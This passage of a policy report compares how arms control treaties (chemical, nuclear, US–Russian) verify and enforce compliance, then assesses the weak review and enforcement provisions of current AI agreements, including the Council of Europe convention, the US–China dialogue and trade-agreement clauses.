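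In October, Russia became the first state to use the convention's right to complain to the Security Council. It proposed that the Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no state had a veto.

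Russia's complaint shows that a government with a weak case and a political motive can use a procedure open to every government. A standing inspectorate could have visited the laboratories and published its findings. That might not have changed Russia's position, but the ten governments that abstained would have had better evidence than two opposing sets of documents.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

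The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check compliance. Each party must declare its weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy both under inspection. The parties declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of them.

The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants, because industry uses many substances that a state could turn into weapons. Inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with the government's declaration, usually after one to five days' notice. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors and carries out roughly 240 industry inspections in a normal year, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

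These routine visits go only to declared sites, so a government that wants to hide a weapons plant can leave it off the list.

#### The unused challenge inspection

The convention deals with hidden sites through challenge inspections. Any party can demand one anywhere in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The timetable leaves that state little time to remove evidence.

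| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only with the votes of three-quarters of its 41 members |
| At least 12 hours before inspectors land | The accused state receives notice |
| Within 12 hours of landing | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 36 hours of landing | Inspectors reach the edge of the site |
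| Within 108 hours of landing | Inspectors go inside |
| Up to 84 hours after that | Inspectors examine the site, for longer only if the state agrees |
| Within 30 days of the inspection | Inspectors finish their report |

The accused state could have as little as five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry. The state may cover secret equipment or limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random, but it must then find another way to answer their concerns. The inspection goes ahead unless a very large majority objects, which favours the accuser. In the North American environmental procedure, by contrast, an investigation needs the governments' approval.

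No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments do not use the procedure when a great power protects the suspected violator. That probably explains some cases, but the United States publicly accused Iran for years of keeping a chemical weapons programme and never asked for an inspection.

An accuser has other reasons to hesitate. It may have to reveal how it obtained its intelligence, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will claim that they have cleared it. The procedure may still deter some states from hiding weapons, since they cannot be sure that nobody will use it, but governments that had given up on the procedure would also leave it unused.

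Governments have preferred asking questions to demanding inspections. Dorn and Scott explain that a party must answer a formal request for clarification within ten days. In October 2021, 45 countries used this rule to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia met the deadline, but it denied responsibility and asked them questions in return. None of the 45 then demanded an inspection.

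#### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. The Security Council decided to impose measures if Syria broke its promises.

Chemical attacks resumed in 2014. The OPCW sent a mission that could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no authority to say who had used it. In 2015, the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to the Islamic State group. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in late 2017.

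Other governments moved the task to a body without vetoes. In June 2018, the convention's parties voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers. Its new team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made and stored them. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of its rights.

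During the negotiations in the 1980s and early 1990s, the United States opposed any vote on whether a state was complying. Dorn and Scott predicted in 2000 that the OPCW would make such decisions anyway, and it later did so in its votes on Syria. Majority voting allowed the case to continue after the veto.

But the penalty was small. Syria could no longer vote, hold office or stand for election to the Executive Council. It still had to admit inspectors, and the convention does not allow the other parties to expel a member. They can recommend sanctions or refer the case to the Security Council, where Russia had a veto. Bromund considers these powers too weak to impress anyone who had watched the attacks in Syria.

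The strongest responses came from outside the treaty. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017 and struck again with Britain and France a year later. Neither operation led Syria to declare the rest of its chemical weapons programme. Inspectors began visiting previously undeclared sites only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them in.

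Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran in the 1980s had even fewer consequences. The UN Secretary-General's investigators confirmed the attacks, but Dorn and Scott report that they drew only criticism because Western governments saw Iraq as an ally against Iran. In both cases, outsiders had good evidence of chemical attacks. The convention improved on the earlier record by producing an official finding and a small penalty, but did not stop the attacks.

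### Nuclear safeguards

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, and they seal containers and install cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 such activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

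IAEA inspections originally covered only what states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and acquired about 400 tonnes of uranium without telling the agency. The IAEA then began to use more satellite images and intelligence from governments. It also started taking swabs at suspected sites, since dust can contain microscopic uranium particles years after the material has gone. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it.

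#### How the IAEA finds non-compliance

Inspectors report a suspected breach to the IAEA's director general, who passes it to the 35 governments on the agency's board. The board decides by majority, with no vetoes. If it finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct the problem and must report the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The IAEA's board can find that a state has breached its agreement by hiding material or refusing inspectors, without proof that the state is building a bomb. It can separately conclude that the agency cannot verify whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. This makes it much harder for a government to benefit from withholding evidence, because doing so gives the board a reason to find against it. In the Guatemalan labour case, by contrast, missing evidence counted against the complainant.

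In an early test, the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance in April 1993, and the agency suspended non-medical aid to the country the following year. The United States threatened sanctions but then negotiated a deal under which, as Dorn and Scott describe it, North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and deliveries of oil. The freeze lasted until 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the problem early and the board had accused North Korea, but other governments found no threat or reward that had a lasting effect.

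#### The finding against Iran in June 2025

The dispute with Iran concerned uranium particles that inspectors had found at places Iran had never declared. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the text of a board resolution, names three sites. The agency had concluded that these sites belonged to an organised secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran kept material or contaminated equipment at one of them until 2018. Iran insisted it had declared everything it had to.

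On 12 June 2025, the board decided that Iran's failure since 2019 to explain these traces was non-compliance. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that 19 members voted in favour, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained. The board postponed its report to the Security Council to give Iran time to cooperate.

Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, DW reported. Inspectors planned to visit the site on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. By November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the site was.

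Israel must have prepared the attack well before the board voted, so the finding cannot have been its main cause. But the vote and the attack came so close together that nobody can say how Iran would have responded to the finding alone.

#### The return of UN sanctions

Three months later, Britain, France and Germany used a different procedure to punish Iran. The Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010 and lifted them under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment. The negotiators knew that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so they designed a procedure called "snapback" to prevent a veto.

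According to UN News (2025), a participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on continuing sanctions relief. If it did not adopt a resolution to continue the relief, the old sanctions returned automatically, so a veto could restore sanctions but not block their return.

The three European governments gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its IAEA obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. They said Iran did not engage seriously with the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran's foreign minister said Iran had made workable proposals.

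On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief for Iran, while nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports that a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

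Iran, Russia and China say the sanctions have no legal force, partly because the United States left the deal in 2018 and the Europeans did not keep their own promises. Iran adds that the resolution containing the procedure expired on 18 October 2025. It repeated this claim in a letter of 2 December 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*. The resolution was due to expire on that date unless the old sanctions had already returned, so the argument about expiry works only if the European notice was invalid.

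The procedure worked as intended, since Russia and China could not stop it, but a UN vote could not make them enforce the sanctions. The restored sanctions also added relatively little to the American ones that had restricted Iran's oil sales and banking since 2018. Making penalties automatic prevents states from blocking them, but the penalties may still be too small to change a government's mind.

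#### What happened to inspectors' access

Iran limited its cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 attacks. On 9 September 2025, the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections (World Nuclear News, *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*). Iran moved to suspend this agreement when the sanctions returned, but some inspections continued. In November, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025).

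The next day, the board demanded information on Iran's enriched uranium and the bombed sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran then formally cancelled the Cairo agreement. By late February 2026, inspectors had not seen the bombed sites, but Newsday reported that Iran had let them visit every undamaged facility at least once since the attacks, except a power plant under construction.

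Iran's second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February. Between then and early June, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). They had no access to any facility over the summer, then returned to Bushehr in September.

The IAEA board kept voting as inspectors' access in Iran shrank. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025) is the source for the November 2025 figures, and the resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), is the source for those from June 2026.

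| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Finds non-compliance, postpones the report to the Security Council | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demands information on uranium stocks and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalls the finding, demands inventories and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

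The four Western governments that proposed the September resolution said in a joint statement that the board was required to report Iran but had put off doing so at each regular meeting for more than a year (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). They argued that waiting had produced no improvement. That seems right, but an earlier report would probably have achieved little either, because UN sanctions had already returned by another route.

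When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, Russia and China allowed the Council to impose sanctions. In 2026 they opposed the report, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely. Relations between the great powers changed over those twenty years while the IAEA's rules stayed the same.

Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November, he proposed "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat). On 19 November,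 Murphy reported that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites and had visited only Bushehr in the past quarter (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

Iran blames the attacks for the loss of monitoring. Its ambassador told the board that Iran would not accept being bombed and then being asked for detailed information about its sites, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. Western governments reply that inspectors are ready and nothing technical prevents a visit. Iran understandably fears that its answers could help an enemy choose targets, but its agreement does not let it suspend inspections on its own. The timing suggests that the two wars reduced access more than the board's votes or the sanctions did, although Iran also cancelled the Cairo agreement in direct response to a vote.

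The attempt to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force left the IAEA unable to say where the most dangerous material is. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent just before the first attacks. This would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The agency believes that more than 200 kg is at one site, but it has not been able to check. Its inability to account for the uranium does not prove that Iran has diverted any. Before the bombing, inspectors could regularly measure this stock, even though Iran was refusing to explain its older activities.

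### Treaties between the United States and Russia

The two largest nuclear powers used inspectors and satellites to check each other's compliance. They had no board or court to judge disputes. Each could respond to a breach by building more weapons, which gave both a reason to comply as long as they wanted the limits.

#### Counting warheads under New START

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellite images show missile silos but not the number of warheads on each missile, so the treaty combined declarations with inspections.

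Twice a year, each side told the other how many missiles, bombers and warheads it had deployed. It also notified the other when it moved or destroyed a missile or bomber. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts stated how many warheads it carried. The hosts then opened the missile's front section, where covers hid the warheads' design but let the inspectors count them. A false declaration was risky because the hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose.

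The rule for bombers was simpler. Each counted as one warhead, although some could carry more than a dozen. The two governments chose this rule partly because bombers are not normally loaded with nuclear weapons, so inspectors would have had nothing to count. Under this rule, both sides could comply fully while having more usable warheads than the official total.

The two countries carried out 328 inspections before stopping in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. It also postponed a meeting of the commission that handled problems under the treaty. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and linked the decision to American support for Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld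 its own data in response.

Russia said it would still respect the limits. Without inspections, the United States could not confirm this with much precision. A State Department report in January 2025 judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) notes that this left the two arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades.

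New START's inspections worked well for nine years. They ended because one government no longer wanted them, not because someone found a way to deceive the inspectors, and the treaty gave the other government no stronger response than to stop cooperating too.

#### The missile dispute under the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. For thirteen years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked what left its gates, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

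The treaty allowed inspections only until 2001. Any later evidence had to come from each country's own intelligence, and this became a problem when Russia developed a new cruise missile, the 9M729.

The United States first raised the missile privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing it beyond 500 km. American officials later said Russia had tested it to a longer range from a fixed launcher and then to a shorter range from a mobile one. The treaty allowed the longer-range tests from fixed launchers for some missiles not meant for use on land. Together, the two kinds of test would have let Russia develop a banned weapon while making each flight look legal. Russia denied the accusations and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 km.

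The treaty had a Special Verification Commission for such disputes, but it consisted only of the two governments and could decide nothing unless both agreed. It met about the missile in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling the dispute. The United States was reluctant to reveal its intelligence and did not publicly confirm the missile's Russian designation until late 2017. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher to foreign officials, but looking at a container does not reveal a missile's range.

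Russia also complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied this. In August 2019, sixteen days after withdrawing from the treaty, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test made the Russian complaint harder to dismiss, although it did not show that the Romanian site could have fired such a missile without modification.

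The United States ended the treaty because it believed Russia had broken it. Bromund defends this approach by comparing treaties to contracts, which are no longer binding when one side cheats. But ending a ban also frees the violator from it. The withdrawal allowed the United States to build similar missiles, which may have given it some leverage, but it also removed the legal objection to Russia's missiles.

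A similar dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar ended better. American satellites discovered the radar in 1983, and the United States raised it for years in the missile defence treaty's commission. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. That commission had no neutral judge either, but anyone could see from a satellite photograph that the radar was far from the border, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted another arms treaty that the United States would not sign while the radar stood. In the INF dispute, the evidence was secret and Russia wanted nothing comparable from the United States.

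### What a count of treaty clauses can show

These cases may not be typical, because researchers and journalists pay most attention to treaties in trouble. Andersson Sundén and colleagues made a wider comparison, using Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements to examine 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Their study was part of a project on lessons for AI.

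In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international organisation 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for bilateral ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two countries can easily arrange to inspect each other, but hundreds cannot, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The Iranian and Syrian cases only partly support the second point, since both governments still called the findings political. International inspectors also use cameras and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors.

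Bilateral treaties make more explicit use of spying. All ten clauses that forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and similar systems are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven that forbid hiding weapons from those systems. Most countries have no comparable satellites, so such clauses would help only a few members of a global treaty.

The percentages seem to count mechanisms, so a treaty with a dozen inspection clauses affects them more than a treaty with one broad right. Such a count also includes the challenge inspection, which nobody has used.

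*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, gives each of 31 agreements a score out of 100 based on the number of mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, who the inspectors are, whether inspections start automatically, the use of satellites, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 53.74 |
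| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights (1992) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.82 |

The researchers chose the weights themselves and gave access and the number of mechanisms more weight than the other features. They disclose this and let users of their online tool change the weights, but other reasonable weights could reorder the list.

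Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think the highest scores came from political symmetry, because each superpower could demand from the other what it was willing to accept itself. This fits the American–Russian treaties but does not explain the Iran deal, in which only Iran accepted new inspections, in return for relief from sanctions.

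None of the six features covers what happens after someone finds a breach, so the score mostly reflects how well a treaty can detect one. The INF Treaty scores almost three times as high as the Biological Weapons Convention, but it collapsed over a missile that the United States and Russia had discussed for six years. The score could help negotiators find gaps in an inspection system. To predict whether states will comply, they would also need to know who would be willing to accuse a violator and whether the accuser could do anything the violator feared.

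## What existing AI agreements require and how they are reviewed

The main international agreements on AI have neither the demanding duties nor the inspectors to check compliance that the strongest arms control treaties have. Governments have written one treaty devoted to AI, the United States and China have announced a dialogue and an emergency channel, and a few trade agreements contain clauses on AI or software.

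| Agreement | Legal status | Substance | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binding once in force | Thin: vague, with broad exclusions | Weak: reports, meetings and negotiation |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political announcement | Thin: exchange views | None |
| AI article in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement | Binding | Thin: make an effort | Fairly strong: arbitration |
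| Source-code article in the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement | Binding | Fairly precise limit on regulators | Strong: panel rulings, then suspension of trade benefits |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature.

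#### What governments must do

The Council of Europe convention (2024) requires each party to adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". These must be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and likelihood of harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government should therefore control software that helps judges decide whom to detain more strictly than software that recommends films. But the convention does not list dangerous uses or prescribe a measure for any of them, so each government decides how serious a risk is and what to do about it.

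The article on bans leaves governments just as free. Under its wording, which already appears in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes the assessment and decides against a ban has complied.

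The convention's duties are also deliberately shallow. According to its official, non-binding explanatory report, the convention is meant to help governments apply their existing human rights obligations to AI, not to create new ones.

#### The option for private companies

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, which include most AI developers, a government must "address risks and impacts" either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures may be voluntary. Each government declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

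*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, lists declarations on how the convention will apply to companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024, before signing the convention, so the convention's rules on companies seem to require little or nothing new of the EU. They could require more of a country with no AI law, unless it chose mild measures.

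#### What the convention leaves out

The convention does not cover national defence. A party also does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still be consistent with international law. Trade panels could check at least some of a government's claim to the security exception in trade law, but the convention has no tribunal to decide whether a government has invoked security honestly.

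The convention also does not apply to research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very powerful model, and have it stolen before release, without the convention applying to the training. Parties must exchange information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

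#### How negotiators weakened the text

The first public draft, from June 2022, was considerably more demanding.

| Subject | First draft, 2022 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same scope as for public bodies | Each government chooses how to address the risks |
| People affected by AI | Rights to human review, to see relevant records and to know they are dealing with AI | General safeguards; governments "seek to ensure" that people know, "as appropriate for the context" |
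| Dangerous systems | Several levels of risk, the highest leading to a ban | Each government assesses whether a ban is needed |
| Use by public bodies | A legal basis and an advance check that the use is necessary and proportionate | Measures consistent with existing human rights duties |
| National oversight | A supervisory authority whose procedure could lead to a ban | One or more independent "mechanisms" |

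Negotiators removed the risk levels and the process through which supervisors could bring about a ban early on. In the July 2023 draft, they also removed the rights of affected people and the direct coverage of companies. Some observers blame these changes on the United States and other states outside the Council of Europe that took part in the negotiations. But governments kept their positions confidential, so outsiders cannot establish who demanded which change.

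Dropping the risk levels may have weakened the convention less than it seems. The EU's AI Act has a high-risk category, but a system that would normally fall into it can be exempt if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The convention's general duties cover every AI system within its scope, so a developer cannot avoid them by disputing how its system is classified. The loss of specific rights matters more, because a person refused a benefit by a computer could have enforced a right to human review in court much more easily than a duty to adopt appropriate measures.

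#### Reports, meetings and disputes

Each party must report within two years of joining, then periodically, on how it has applied the convention to public bodies and companies. The report goes to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of government representatives, which decides the report's format and how to handle it. Unlike the Paris Agreement, the convention does not require a team of experts to examine the reports. The Conference could create such a review, but it must adopt its own rules by consensus, so a single reluctant government may be able to keep the review weak.

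The Conference can also discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the text. If two parties disagree about whether one has broken the convention, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". The accused government can refuse arbitration and keep negotiating indefinitely. The convention gives individuals no international body to complain to and sets no penalty for a breach.

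The convention's obligations and procedures are therefore both weak. Better reports would mostly show that governments had chosen different measures, without establishing that any had chosen wrongly.

The convention is most likely to be enforced through national institutions and existing courts. Each party must set up independent oversight with the powers and resources to do its job, which gives campaigners something fairly concrete to demand. Fifteen of the signatories belong to the Council of Europe and accept binding judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. In a case about AI, that court could use the convention's principles to interpret older rights, such as privacy. Enforcement would then depend more on the older treaty and its court than on the new convention.

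#### Who has joined

Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The others include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU. By late October, only the EU had ratified, according to Overheid.nl.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. It was therefore not in force in December 2026, and no government has to submit a report yet.

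China has not signed the convention. Because China did not take part in the negotiations, it can join only by invitation after the convention takes effect, and every existing party must agree. Any party can leave with about three to four months' notice.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries, so an agreement between them could matter more than the convention. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026, and each government then published its own account.

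War on the Rocks (2026), an American website on defence policy, quotes both versions. In the American version, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would hold the next exchange by November. They also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version is looser. It says the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse. It also says AI "must be kept under human control", a principle missing from the quoted American text.

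The two governments even gave different accounts of the terminology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording.

#### When would anyone use the channel?

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese bank. The US government might call Beijing at once, wait until it understands what happened, or stay silent to protect the company. China could complain about any of these choices, but it could not show that the United States had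 missed a deadline or withheld a fact it had promised to disclose.

The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents shows how governments could fill this gap. It requires a state to notify others when an accident releases radioactive material that could affect another country, and to report details including the time, place and nature of the accident. The duty is modest because it does not make reactors safer, but other governments can tell whether a state has complied once they detect the radiation.

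Even the deadline for the next exchange is hard to use as a test. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggests that the deadline referred to the presidents' November meeting in China. If so, a summit that was already scheduled would have met it.

#### What the two presidents added at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi said the two countries should improve their communication on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

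The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific promise in a television interview. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

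In 2024, the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more, since armies use AI to choose targets, intercept missiles and plan supplies. But he did not explain what counts as a "major" action, or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is "involved". A later American or Chinese government could also say that its president meant something else, because the public has only Bessent's summary.

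#### Is a channel without verification worth having?

War on the Rocks concludes that the dialogue and channel are not arms control because they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. It treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid a war neither wants.

Such measures have sometimes been useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In October 2016, Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. These cases show that a hotline can carry an urgent message, but not whether the message changed what the other side did. Governments can also easily stop cooperating. In 2023, Russia announced that it would no longer share information about its forces under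 the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the US-China dialogue should stay modest. They want technical experts and senior officials to exchange good practice on shared problems, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, without negotiating an arms control deal or discussing export controls.

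This advice fits the politics of late 2026. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Trump told the regional summit there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. Talks that required either government to give up an advantage might have ended quickly. But exchanging good practice helps most with accidents that both sides want to prevent, and would do little about a risk that one side had chosen to accept to stay ahead.

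### AI and source code in trade agreements

Many trade agreements already have arbitration and penalties, but their AI clauses are so weak that arbitrators would have almost nothing to enforce.

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in 2020. Under Article 8.2, the parties "shall endeavour to promote" ethical and governance frameworks for AI, and to consider internationally recognised principles such as transparency and fairness. DEPA provides for mediation and arbitration. It exempts four articles from these procedures, including those on data transfers and the location of computers, but not the article on AI. A party could therefore take another to arbitration for failing to promote responsible AI.

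A government that brought a complaint would probably lose. The experts in the EU's labour case against Korea showed that a promise to make an effort can require something, so a tribunal might rule against a government that had done nothing. But a government could defend itself with almost any published guidance. Singapore issued a voluntary AI framework in 2019, the year before it signed the agreement, so it may have already met much of this duty when it signed.

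#### The ban on demanding source code

Trade negotiators wrote much firmer rules to protect software companies. Article 19.16 of the USMCA bars governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. The agreement's ordinary dispute procedure applies, so a government that broke this rule could lose trade benefits.

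An exception in the article lets regulators and courts require a company to hand over code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. For example, if Canada suspected that an American company's hiring software discriminated against women, its regulator could demand the code for that inquiry. A law that required every foreign developer to submit its code before selling hiring software in Canada would be harder to defend, because the demand would be a condition of sale and a routine check of every product might not count as "specific".

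Critics of the ban worry that regulators will be able to read the code only after a system has hurt someone. Supporters reply that some governments have demanded code to pass it to local competitors. Companies do need some protection, but the exception could have explicitly covered routine safety checks.

The ban may matter less for advanced AI than for ordinary software. Much of a modern model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers produced by training, and it is doubtful whether these count as source code or an algorithm. A regulator can also learn a lot about a model by giving it test questions, without access to its code.

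The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, bars governments from requiring access to source code, but only for mass-market software that is not used for critical infrastructure. It still lets governments require changes to code so that a product complies with the law. RCEP, an Asian trade agreement that includes China, has no such ban, and its members cannot use its dispute procedure for disagreements over electronic commerce.

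The United States had promoted these bans, but it withdrew its support for one in WTO talks in October 2023 to leave room for domestic regulation. The enforceable clauses restrict governments that might regulate AI, while the clauses meant to make AI safer require only effort. Software exporters had a clear commercial interest in the enforceable clauses, which probably explains much of the difference.

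### The case for starting with a framework

A weak first agreement could still be a sensible start. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine a framework convention for AI, the model governments used for the ozone layer. They recommend a hybrid, in which the first text would be broad but would contain specific obligations where governments already agree.

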